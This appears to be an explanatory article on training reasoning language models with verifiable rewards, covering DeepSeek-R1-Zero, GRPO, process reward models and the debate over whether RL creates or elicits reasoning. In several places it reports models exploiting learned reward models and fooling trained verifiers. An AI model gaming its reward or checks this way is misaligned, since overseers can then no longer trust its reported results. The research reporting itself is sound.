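# Reinforcement learning for reasoning models with little human supervision, and what it changes about risk

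## What counts as human supervision when a reasoning model is trained?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. Since 2025 the usual way to build one has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. In the best-known version, a computer program scores the attempts by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code the model wrote. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, credit it with much of the recent progress of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 in mathematics, coding and science. They say its main constraint is that correct answers take a lot of human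 effort to collect, and reliable ones become scarce as models approach or pass expert level.

Human supervision here means any information people supply to steer training: worked solutions, marks on individual steps, preferences, correct answers, the problems themselves, tests, simulated settings and reviews. A method can drop one of these and rely more on another. People sometimes say a reasoning model taught itself when nobody had to write solutions or read its attempts. It may be true that no human wrote the reasoning the model learned from during reinforcement learning, but people supply some information in every method described below.

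### From predicting text to earning rewards

A school-level problem is enough to illustrate the stages of training. The following one comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Four times two dozen is 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

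Training begins with text prediction. The model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to guess the next token (a word or a piece of one) more accurately, which produces a base model. Given the cookie problem, a base model might continue with a solution or with the next question on an imaginary worksheet, since both are plausible. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Nobody wrote that text to steer a language model, so it falls outside the definition of supervision above, but it is full of human reasoning. The DeepSeek-AI team (2025) acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the text included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

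Fine-tuning on demonstrations comes next. The standard account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote the responses they wanted to see for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to reproduce those responses. For the cookie problem, a demonstration would be the short calculation given above. Its intermediate lines are the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 6 billion parameters to give the answer directly, without these lines, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

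InstructGPT's contractors then ranked responses instead of writing them. They saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and put them in order, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. From rankings on 33,000 prompts the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, *r*. They trained it so that the gap between two scores predicts which response a labeler would choose:

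P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 2 therefore means that the model expects the labeler to prefer A about 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning itself starts at this stage. The language model is now called the policy, and it gives a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. The reward is the number that the reward model gives a finished response. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy towards responses with higher rewards, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from the fine-tuned model it started as. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, because the reward model scored the responses in place of the labelers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had not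 been trained on about 70% of the time.

RLVR keeps this machinery and replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published training recipe, introduced the name. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the verifier's output is

v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise,

with α set to 10. Training then maximises the average of v(x, y) − β·KL(policy ‖ starting model). The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving.

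Suppose the policy attempts the cookie problem eight times, and five attempts end in 6 while the others end in 8, 12 and 96. The program extracts the last number from each attempt, compares it with 6, and gives the five that match a reward of 10 and the other three a reward of 0. Training then raises the probability of the five and lowers that of the others. No one has written or read any of the working. The weakness is that wrong working can also earn the full reward, as when an attempt just adds the 4 and the 2 in the question to get 6. Cobbe and colleagues had already noticed that some solutions in their data reached the right answer by flawed reasoning.

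When RLVR was first named, it added to other forms of supervision instead of replacing them. The *Tulu 3* recipe applied it last, after demonstrations and preference training, to roughly 30,000 prompts that each came with a way to check the response. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, the model with 8 billion parameters went from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the one with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%. Preference data also influenced the RLVR stage itself. PPO relies on a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished attempt will earn, and *Tulu 3* reports the best results when that network started out as a preference-trained reward model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero later applied verifiable rewards directly to a base model.

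### What people supply, and what can take its place

Researchers have tried to do without each kind of human input, in roughly the following order. The order is mostly for convenience, and only loosely chronological, because many projects removed several kinds at once or put some back.

| Human supervision | What a person does | What a method without it uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Writes out a full solution for the model to imitate | The model's own attempts, kept or rewarded when they succeed |
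| Step labels | Marks each step of a solution as right or wrong | A reward for the final result alone, or step scores that a computer estimates |
| Preference rankings | Puts several responses in order of quality | A verifier where the task allows one, otherwise a model judge (a language model that grades outputs) |
| Reference answers | Supplies the correct answer for marking attempts | Agreement among the model's attempts, the model's confidence, or a program that can check an answer without knowing it beforehand |
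| Problems | Writes, collects and selects the questions | A model that sets problems for itself or for another model |
| Verifiers and environments | Writes the answer matcher, the tests, the rules or the simulated setting | Model-written tests and settings, or a model judge, usually within a framework that people designed |

Step labels take the most human work of any item on the list, and there is good evidence that they carry extra information. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. A labeler would catch the error in the first line of the attempt that adds 4 and 2. The project gathered 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. When that model picked one solution out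 of many for each of 500 competition problems, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On recent school and competition exams it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The two reward models had different training data, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of step labels. A smaller experiment with identical data also favored step labels, but a large reward model supplied them in place of people.

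Few projects can afford labels on that scale. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to have the model finish a partial solution many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. After "8 dozen cookies" most continuations would presumably reach 6, and after "8 cookies" few would. This replaces the person who marks the steps but still requires a reference answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) aims to produce step labels without either one, by using more computation on a model's own checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that using a learned model to judge steps brings back problems RLVR had removed for the final answer, because such a judge is opaque and can be gamed. It proposes checking individual steps with programs instead. Most RLVR avoids the issue by rewarding only the final answer.

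A large set of reference answers represents a lot of expert work, even though each answer is short. For DeepSeek-R1, the DeepSeek-AI team used 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. In mathematics, an attempt earned 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. Somebody had to know those answers, even if that person was an examiner with no connection to DeepSeek.

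Without reference answers, a method might reward whichever answer the model gives most often. In the cookie example, five of the eight attempts ended in 6, so a majority vote would reward 6, the correct answer. Had five ended in 96, it would have rewarded 96. He et al. call this kind of training unsupervised, though their main experiments trained the model on an existing collection of math problems, DAPO-17k. In this literature, "unsupervised" generally means without reference answers, not without human involvement.

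Verifiers also contain human decisions, and even mundane ones can matter. For example, someone has to decide how an answer matcher will find the answer in a model's text before comparing it with the correct one. *Tulu 3* reports that models often ignored the expected format on MATH, a set of competition problems. Trying three ways of locating the answer instead of one sometimes raised the reported score by as much as 10 points, even though the models were no better at mathematics.

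Models can write some of the checks. The DeepSeek-AI team lacked the original tests for some 7,600 programming-contest problems, so it had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test cases. The team then threw out the cases that known correct submissions failed and selected those that exposed faults in incorrect ones. Human contestants presumably wrote those submissions, so the choice of machine-made tests still depended on human work.

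### Why checking can be easier than solving

RLVR is practical because, for some tasks, checking a solution takes far less effort than finding one. According to He and colleagues, finding a solution may require searching an exponentially large space of possibilities, while a fixed procedure can often check a candidate quickly.

The DeepSeek-R1 training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem gave the model a description of the bug, the faulty code, and a set of tests, some or all of which the code failed. To solve one, the model has to work out what the code should do, find the bug, and fix it without breaking anything else. A computer checks the repair by running the tests, which requires no understanding of the code. Passing the tests shows only that the code works in the cases they cover. A function meant to add up the first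 *n* odd numbers might return the correct answer, *n*², for every *n* from 1 to 1,000 and still be wrong at 1,001.

A formal proof closes that gap. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a program checks that every step of a proof follows from axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A Lean proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² covers every *n*. He and colleagues observe that a theorem may take a mathematician weeks or years to prove, while Lean can check a proposed proof in seconds. Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, so it can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

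Many tasks cannot be checked so easily by a program. The DeepSeek-AI team left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning data because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. A trained model can do the checking instead, but then searching through more candidate solutions can make the results worse. The "verifiers" in the title of Cobbe and colleagues' paper were trained models, not programs, and choosing the top-scoring solution from a larger pool helped only up to about 400 candidates per problem. Beyond that, performance began to fall, which the researchers attributed to solutions that fooled the verifier. He and colleagues argue that external checks avoid this problem, since a compiler does not become less reliable as the model improves. That is true of a compiler, but less clearly true of a test suite, because a stronger model may also be better at finding what the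 tests leave out.

Board games showed early on how far training with an exact check can go. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reached superhuman play without studying any human games, but they had the exact rules, which also determined who had won. For language models, the forerunner was *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own chains of thought that had ended in the right answer. It started from about ten worked examples and had a reference answer for every question.

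## How did DeepSeek-R1-Zero learn to reason without human worked solutions?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed no worked examples, whereas STaR needed about ten to start. The DeepSeek-AI team trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the team says it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model tried. Human solutions also tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into finding them, so a model that imitates them gets little practice at either.

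Besides the problem, the model received only a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers, with the thinking and the answer in separate tags. The template contained no advice on how to think.

### One training step

The model writes a group of attempts at each question. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. DeepSeek used groups of 16, but for a simpler example, suppose the model writes eight attempts and two end in the right answer. The verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

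PPO would now use its reward-estimating network, known as the value model. It is usually about as large as the policy, and it has a hard job when attempts are long, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, drops the value model and compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, *A* is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in the group. In the example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

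A correct attempt counts for more when few others in its group are correct. If one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87. If 15 are correct, each gets +0.26 and the failure gets −3.87. When all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The model therefore learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and these become scarcer as it improves. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, keeps drawing samples until each group contains both successes and failures. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *FIPO* that DAPO had to draw more and more samples as training went on.

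A program scored R1-Zero's attempts, so Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* is misleading here when it describes GRPO as a way for the model to score its own attempts. GRPO only replaced the value model's estimate of how well an attempt should do with the group's average score. This is mostly a convenience. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the DeepSeek-AI team compared GRPO with PPO on competition math, using a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but came close to GRPO after it was tuned to rely less on the value model's running estimates.

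Once it has the advantages, training makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable. For each attempt it tries to increase

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β·KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The ratio is the attempt's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The two policies differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512, and updated the model after each batch. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since generating the attempts.

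Clipping limits how much training can gain from any one attempt. If ε were 0.2, a correct attempt would stop contributing once its probability had risen by 20%. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an ε of 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the later and more polished model. That lets the ratio of an attempt's new probability to its old one rise to 11. It puts no limit on how far training can push a wrong attempt down, because the lower limit on the ratio would be −9 and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. The team found that lower values of ε cut off learning for many tokens and higher ones could make training unstable.

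The KL term penalizes drift from a reference model, as in the previous formula for RLVR. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to the base model. The full run had 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model about 25 times.

R1-Zero's reward had a second part, with equal weight, for putting the thinking inside the right tags. Once every attempt in a group does this, the bonus raises all the rewards equally, so the advantages depend only on the mark for the answer.

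### What changed during training

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Older commentary, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives a final single-attempt accuracy of 71.0%, a figure from the first version of DeepSeek's preprint.

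Most of the improvement came on harder problems. On MATH, which has five difficulty levels, accuracy at levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 0.90 to 0.95 and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 0.78 to 0.95 at level 4 and from about 0.55 to 0.90 at level 5.

Some of these questions could have been in the base model's training text, which runs to July 2024. The DeepSeek-AI team removed passages that shared ten-token sequences with test questions, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but acknowledges that this would miss paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad is a better check because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, so memorized answers can't explain much of its ability.

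The attempts also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody told the model to write more. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint attributes a jump in both length and accuracy at that point to this change. The *Nature* paper therefore overstates its case when it says the growth was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

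To measure changes in the reasoning, three experts listed words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "check" and "but". According to the supplement, the count of these words rose 5- to 7-fold over training. Longer answers would raise this count even if the model reflected no more often per page, and "but" has many other uses. The change in "wait" is more striking, as the word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

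The best-known example of the new behavior is what the researchers call an "aha moment". An intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice and got an unwieldy fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait", described this as an aha moment, and started again from the original equation. The researchers treat the spread of "wait" as a distinct change in how the model reasons. But the spikes in its use came at roughly the time the limit on response length doubled, so the extra room may have contributed to them.

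### Why a reward for the answer can favor checking

The reward contained nothing about checking or backtracking. It could still encourage both, provided they made a correct answer more likely.

Suppose the model solves a problem 40% of the time without checking its work, and sometimes adds a check at the end. The check finds half of the mistakes, the model fixes half of those, and it never makes a correct answer wrong. Attempts with a check then succeed 55% of the time, which is the original 40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%. If half of the attempts in a large group include a check, 47.5% of the group will be correct on average. The average advantage is then about +0.15 for attempts with a check and about −0.15 for attempts without one, so over many groups, training makes checking more common.

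The same arithmetic applies to backtracking. An attempt that abandons a hopeless approach and finds a better one still earns the full reward, as long as it stays within the length limit. If checks mostly led the model to change right answers to wrong ones, training would discourage them. This learning can start only if the model already writes checks occasionally, and DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of text that contained them.

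R1's measured behavior fits this account. On competition problems from 2024, R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens for the easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. The DeepSeek-AI team contrasts this with a majority vote among 64 separate attempts by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length. Voting raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The team argues that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a model can correct its mistakes within one long attempt. R1 and GPT-4o are very different models, so the comparison can't show how much of R1's lead comes from self-correction.

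GRPO could also lengthen answers to hard problems without improving them. As Ma and colleagues describe the method, each attempt's contribution to the training objective is averaged over its tokens, so a long wrong attempt is penalized less per token than a short wrong one. More text and more words like "wait" are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy also rises, as it did for R1-Zero.

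### The human input that remained

R1-Zero learned without human solutions, step labels or preference rankings, but people had to supply nearly everything else. The supplement lists about 17,000 coding problems in addition to the math, science and logic questions described earlier, all with reference answers or tests. The math problems came from competitions ranging from regional contests to international olympiads. Software generated some of the logic puzzles, and others came from the web.

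The figures for the dataset's size are inconsistent. Training used 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or 332,800 questions in total, which the preprint describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a pool of about 208,000 problems, but the supplement gives roughly 80,000. Either way, people did a large amount of work writing these exams, contests and puzzles, usually for other people to solve.

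The science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options each. A model guessing blindly at a question with four options would be right about a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess would earn the same +1.73 as a sound derivation in the earlier example. Over many attempts these accidental rewards tend to cancel out because they favor no particular way of reasoning, but they still add noise that problems with numerical answers mostly avoid.

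People also wrote the template, the answer matcher and the format rule, and chose when to raise the length limit. They decided against a learned reward model for reasoning because they had seen models exploit such rewards in large-scale training.

### What DeepSeek added to make R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a thought. The model was also poor at writing and general conversation, which its training had not covered. To make R1, the DeepSeek-AI team added several kinds of human supervision that R1-Zero's training had left out.

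DeepSeek-R1's training began with several thousand examples. R1-Zero generated multiple attempts at each problem, and the team kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples in that style, and people checked the results. The team chose this style largely for commercial reasons, since users preferred reasoning that sounded like a person thinking aloud. As a result, R1's reasoning uses "I" more often than R1-Zero's. The team warns that the style may earn unwarranted trust, and that it mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and does not indicate human-like intelligence.

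The team trained the base model on this set, then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and an extra reward for keeping to one language. To build a much larger fine-tuning set, the team sampled several responses to each problem from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones, which yielded about 600,000 reasoning samples. Where a program could not check the answer, DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, compared it with a reference answer. About 200,000 more samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Some came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, and human annotators checked the outputs for which a model had written the reasoning.

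The last stage combined verifiable rewards with two reward models. One scored helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, rather than humans, ranked each pair, judging it four times with the order shuffled. The other scored safety and was trained on 106,000 responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. The team used the preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit them.

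The scores of the intermediate models, Dev1 to Dev3, show roughly what each stage contributed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a model judge to compare responses to general requests.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
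| Dev1 | Fine-tuned the base model on the starting set | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Trained Dev1 with verifiable rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuned the base model on the 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Trained Dev3 with verifiable rewards and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

With this extra input, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. It did worse than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). Its large gains were in following instructions, answering general requests and coding. Human-styled reasoning was therefore close to unnecessary for mathematics, though a usable product needed much more than a verifier.

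Dev1 started from the base model, which had scored 15.6% on AIME, and reached 59.0% after learning from a few thousand examples. Imitation can pass on a way of reasoning with much less training than reinforcement learning needs to discover it. But R1-Zero first had to discover the reasoning that Dev1 imitated, and people only edited R1-Zero's output.

### What did not work

DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer and began to repeat themselves without becoming more accurate. The team then moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, all of which improved substantially. It concluded that the success of reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

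Size can't be the whole explanation, because the supplement also reports a success with a 7-billion-parameter model. Alibaba's Qwen team had specialized that model, Qwen2-Math-7B, in mathematics before DeepSeek trained it. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning. A small model can apparently benefit if it is already good enough at mathematics to succeed occasionally, since a model that never succeeds gets a reward of zero for every answer in a group.

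Reinforcement learning worked on a smaller model, but training the model to imitate a larger one worked better. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A model of the same size reached 72.6% when DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the 800,000 samples.

The team also tried rewarding individual steps with a process reward model, the kind that Lightman and colleagues trained on human labels. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define. It was also hard to decide whether a step was correct, because models labeled steps unreliably and human labeling would not scale. The policy also learned to exploit the reward model, which then needed retraining. A process reward model was still useful for choosing the best of several finished answers, but the benefit in training did not justify the extra computation.

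The third failure was Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero used to explore possible moves. The team had the model divide its answers into parts so that a search, guided by a value model, could try different continuations of each. Training on the successful answers was meant to improve both models for the next round. But text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game can. Capping the number of continuations left the search stuck on mediocre answers, and the team could not train a value model accurate enough to guide it well. With a value model trained beforehand, the search did improve the model's answers, but repeated rounds of search and training did not produce steady improvement. The DeepSeek-AI team cautions that its failures do not prove these approaches can't work, but they help explain why it settled for a simple reward based on the final answer.

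### One mark for thousands of tokens

The crudeness of this reward is also the main objection to the method. Working out which parts of an attempt deserve the reward is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens per attempt on AIME 2025. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, and about 0.8 of a bit when a quarter of the attempts succeed. At that success rate, GRPO gives every token in a correct attempt the same +1.73, whether it begins the decisive idea, is a comma, or belongs to a mistake the model later corrected.

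R1-Zero shows that training can succeed without solving this problem, because errors in assigning credit average out over many attempts. A useful step appears more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so training makes it more likely overall. A useless step appears about equally in both, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. But this takes a great many attempts. Earlier work by the Qwen researchers, which *FIPO* cites, found that reinforcement learning left the model's choice of next token unchanged at more than 98% of positions. If so few positions matter, most of each update goes to tokens that didn't need to change.

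Human labels for each step would supply the missing information, but at the cost described earlier, so most research looks for a substitute. VinePPO (2025), like MM-PRM, completes partial solutions many times. It then gives each step credit according to how the chance of success changes. It needs no value model, but it multiplies the amount of text the model has to generate. InT (2026) has the model propose a change to one of its own steps and tests whether the outcome changes. PRL (2026) mathematically derives a score for each step from the training objective.

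FIPO, which Ma and colleagues developed at Alibaba, needs no extra attempts. For each token, it adds up how much the latest updates have changed the log-probabilities of that token and the ones after it, with the influence of later tokens halving every 32 positions. If training has been making the continuation more likely, FIPO multiplies the token's advantage by a larger weight. The weight can range from 1 to 1.2 in the main experiment, so tokens in the correct attempts of the earlier example would get between +1.73 and +2.08. An early version without safeguards collapsed after about 70 steps, and the researchers had to exclude tokens whose probabilities had changed too sharply.

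The researchers tested the method on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, using the same math problems as DAPO. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 56%, with a peak of 58%, compared with 50% for DAPO. On AIME 2025 it was 43%, compared with 38%. The average answer grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000. This extra length may have produced much of the gain, which makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers regard it as deeper reasoning made possible by better credit assignment. They acknowledge that longer answers make the model more expensive to run, and that they have tested the method only on mathematics and on few models.

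FIPO's weights also contain no new evidence about which steps were correct, because they come from changes that the same right-or-wrong marks produced in earlier updates. Zhang classes such scores as proxies until someone checks them by rerunning an attempt with the step changed, and says the same of value models and model judges.

Such checks become harder when a model acts over many turns, using tools or browsing the web. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a single mark at the end, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times noisier than in a one-turn problem. One bad tool call on the third turn can make an attempt fail, and every sensible action after it gets the same penalty. Methods such as *TRACE* (2026) assign credit turn by turn, without training another model or replaying the task from the middle. Replaying is often impossible because a website or database may have changed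 in ways the model's transcript does not record. Zhang proves that in such cases the transcript and the final mark may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt.

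## Does reinforcement learning create reasoning or draw out what the base model already had?

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME fivefold without any worked solutions. It may have taught the model to reason in ways it previously couldn't. Alternatively, DeepSeek-V3-Base may have already learned this kind of reasoning from human text but used it only occasionally, and reinforcement learning made it do so reliably. Researchers often call this second process elicitation or sharpening.

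If training mostly draws out existing ability, the base model should solve almost every problem the trained model solves, as long as it gets enough attempts. Even a very poor reward might work, because there would be little to teach. If training creates ability, the trained model should regularly solve some problems that the base model fails even after many attempts. The number of attempts has to be limited, because a language model gives every token some probability and would eventually produce any solution by chance. In practice the dispute is about hundreds or thousands of attempts.

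### How accuracy can rise while fewer problems are solvable

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers sample *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all wrong. With one correct attempt out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy.

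Suppose a base model is given 100 problems. It solves 50 of them on 20% of its attempts, another 20 on 2% of its attempts, and the other 30 never. Its pass@1 is 10.4%. Its pass@256 is 69.9%, because 256 attempts are nearly always enough to solve a problem with a 2% success rate. Training then raises the success rate on the first 50 problems to 80% and lowers it on the 20 harder ones to 0.5%. Pass@1 rises to 40.1%, but pass@256 falls to 64.5%.

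Training can make the harder problems even harder for the model to solve. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 85% of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, training makes the model's answers less varied, so rare solutions can disappear.

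### What base models can do with enough attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with images, sampling up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

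In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and measured it as training went on (all figures in percent):

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

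After step 150, training mostly helped with problems the model had already practiced. Accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points.

The base models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

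Lucky guesses make the mathematics results harder to interpret. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) warns that a base model can also reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that looked guessable and read the successful attempts at the hardest ones left. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. This suggests its successes were not all luck, but six problems is a tiny sample. The coding results are stronger evidence, since guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

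By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can add reasoning the base model lacked, whereas RLVR stays within what the base model could already produce. But their experiment ran for only 450 steps on a model with 7 billion parameters, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and was almost a hundred times larger. They leave open whether more training would change the result.

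### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

One of their examples shows a base model checking and correcting its work before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B had to work out how many of a town's 900 residents owned all of four given items. Its first calculation gave a negative number of residents. It wrote that this was impossible and started again, arrived at 900 = 1,924, noted another error, and eventually reached the correct answer, 73. The researchers chose this response by hand from 2,048 attempts, and some of its equations are still wrong.

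*There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Yue and colleagues cite, also traces reflective behavior to the base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found backtracking and verification in base models too. The "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning creates self-correction, though training clearly made it more common.

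Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a base model's output has to change to match the gains from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, and accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's most common opening, recovered 35% of the gain.

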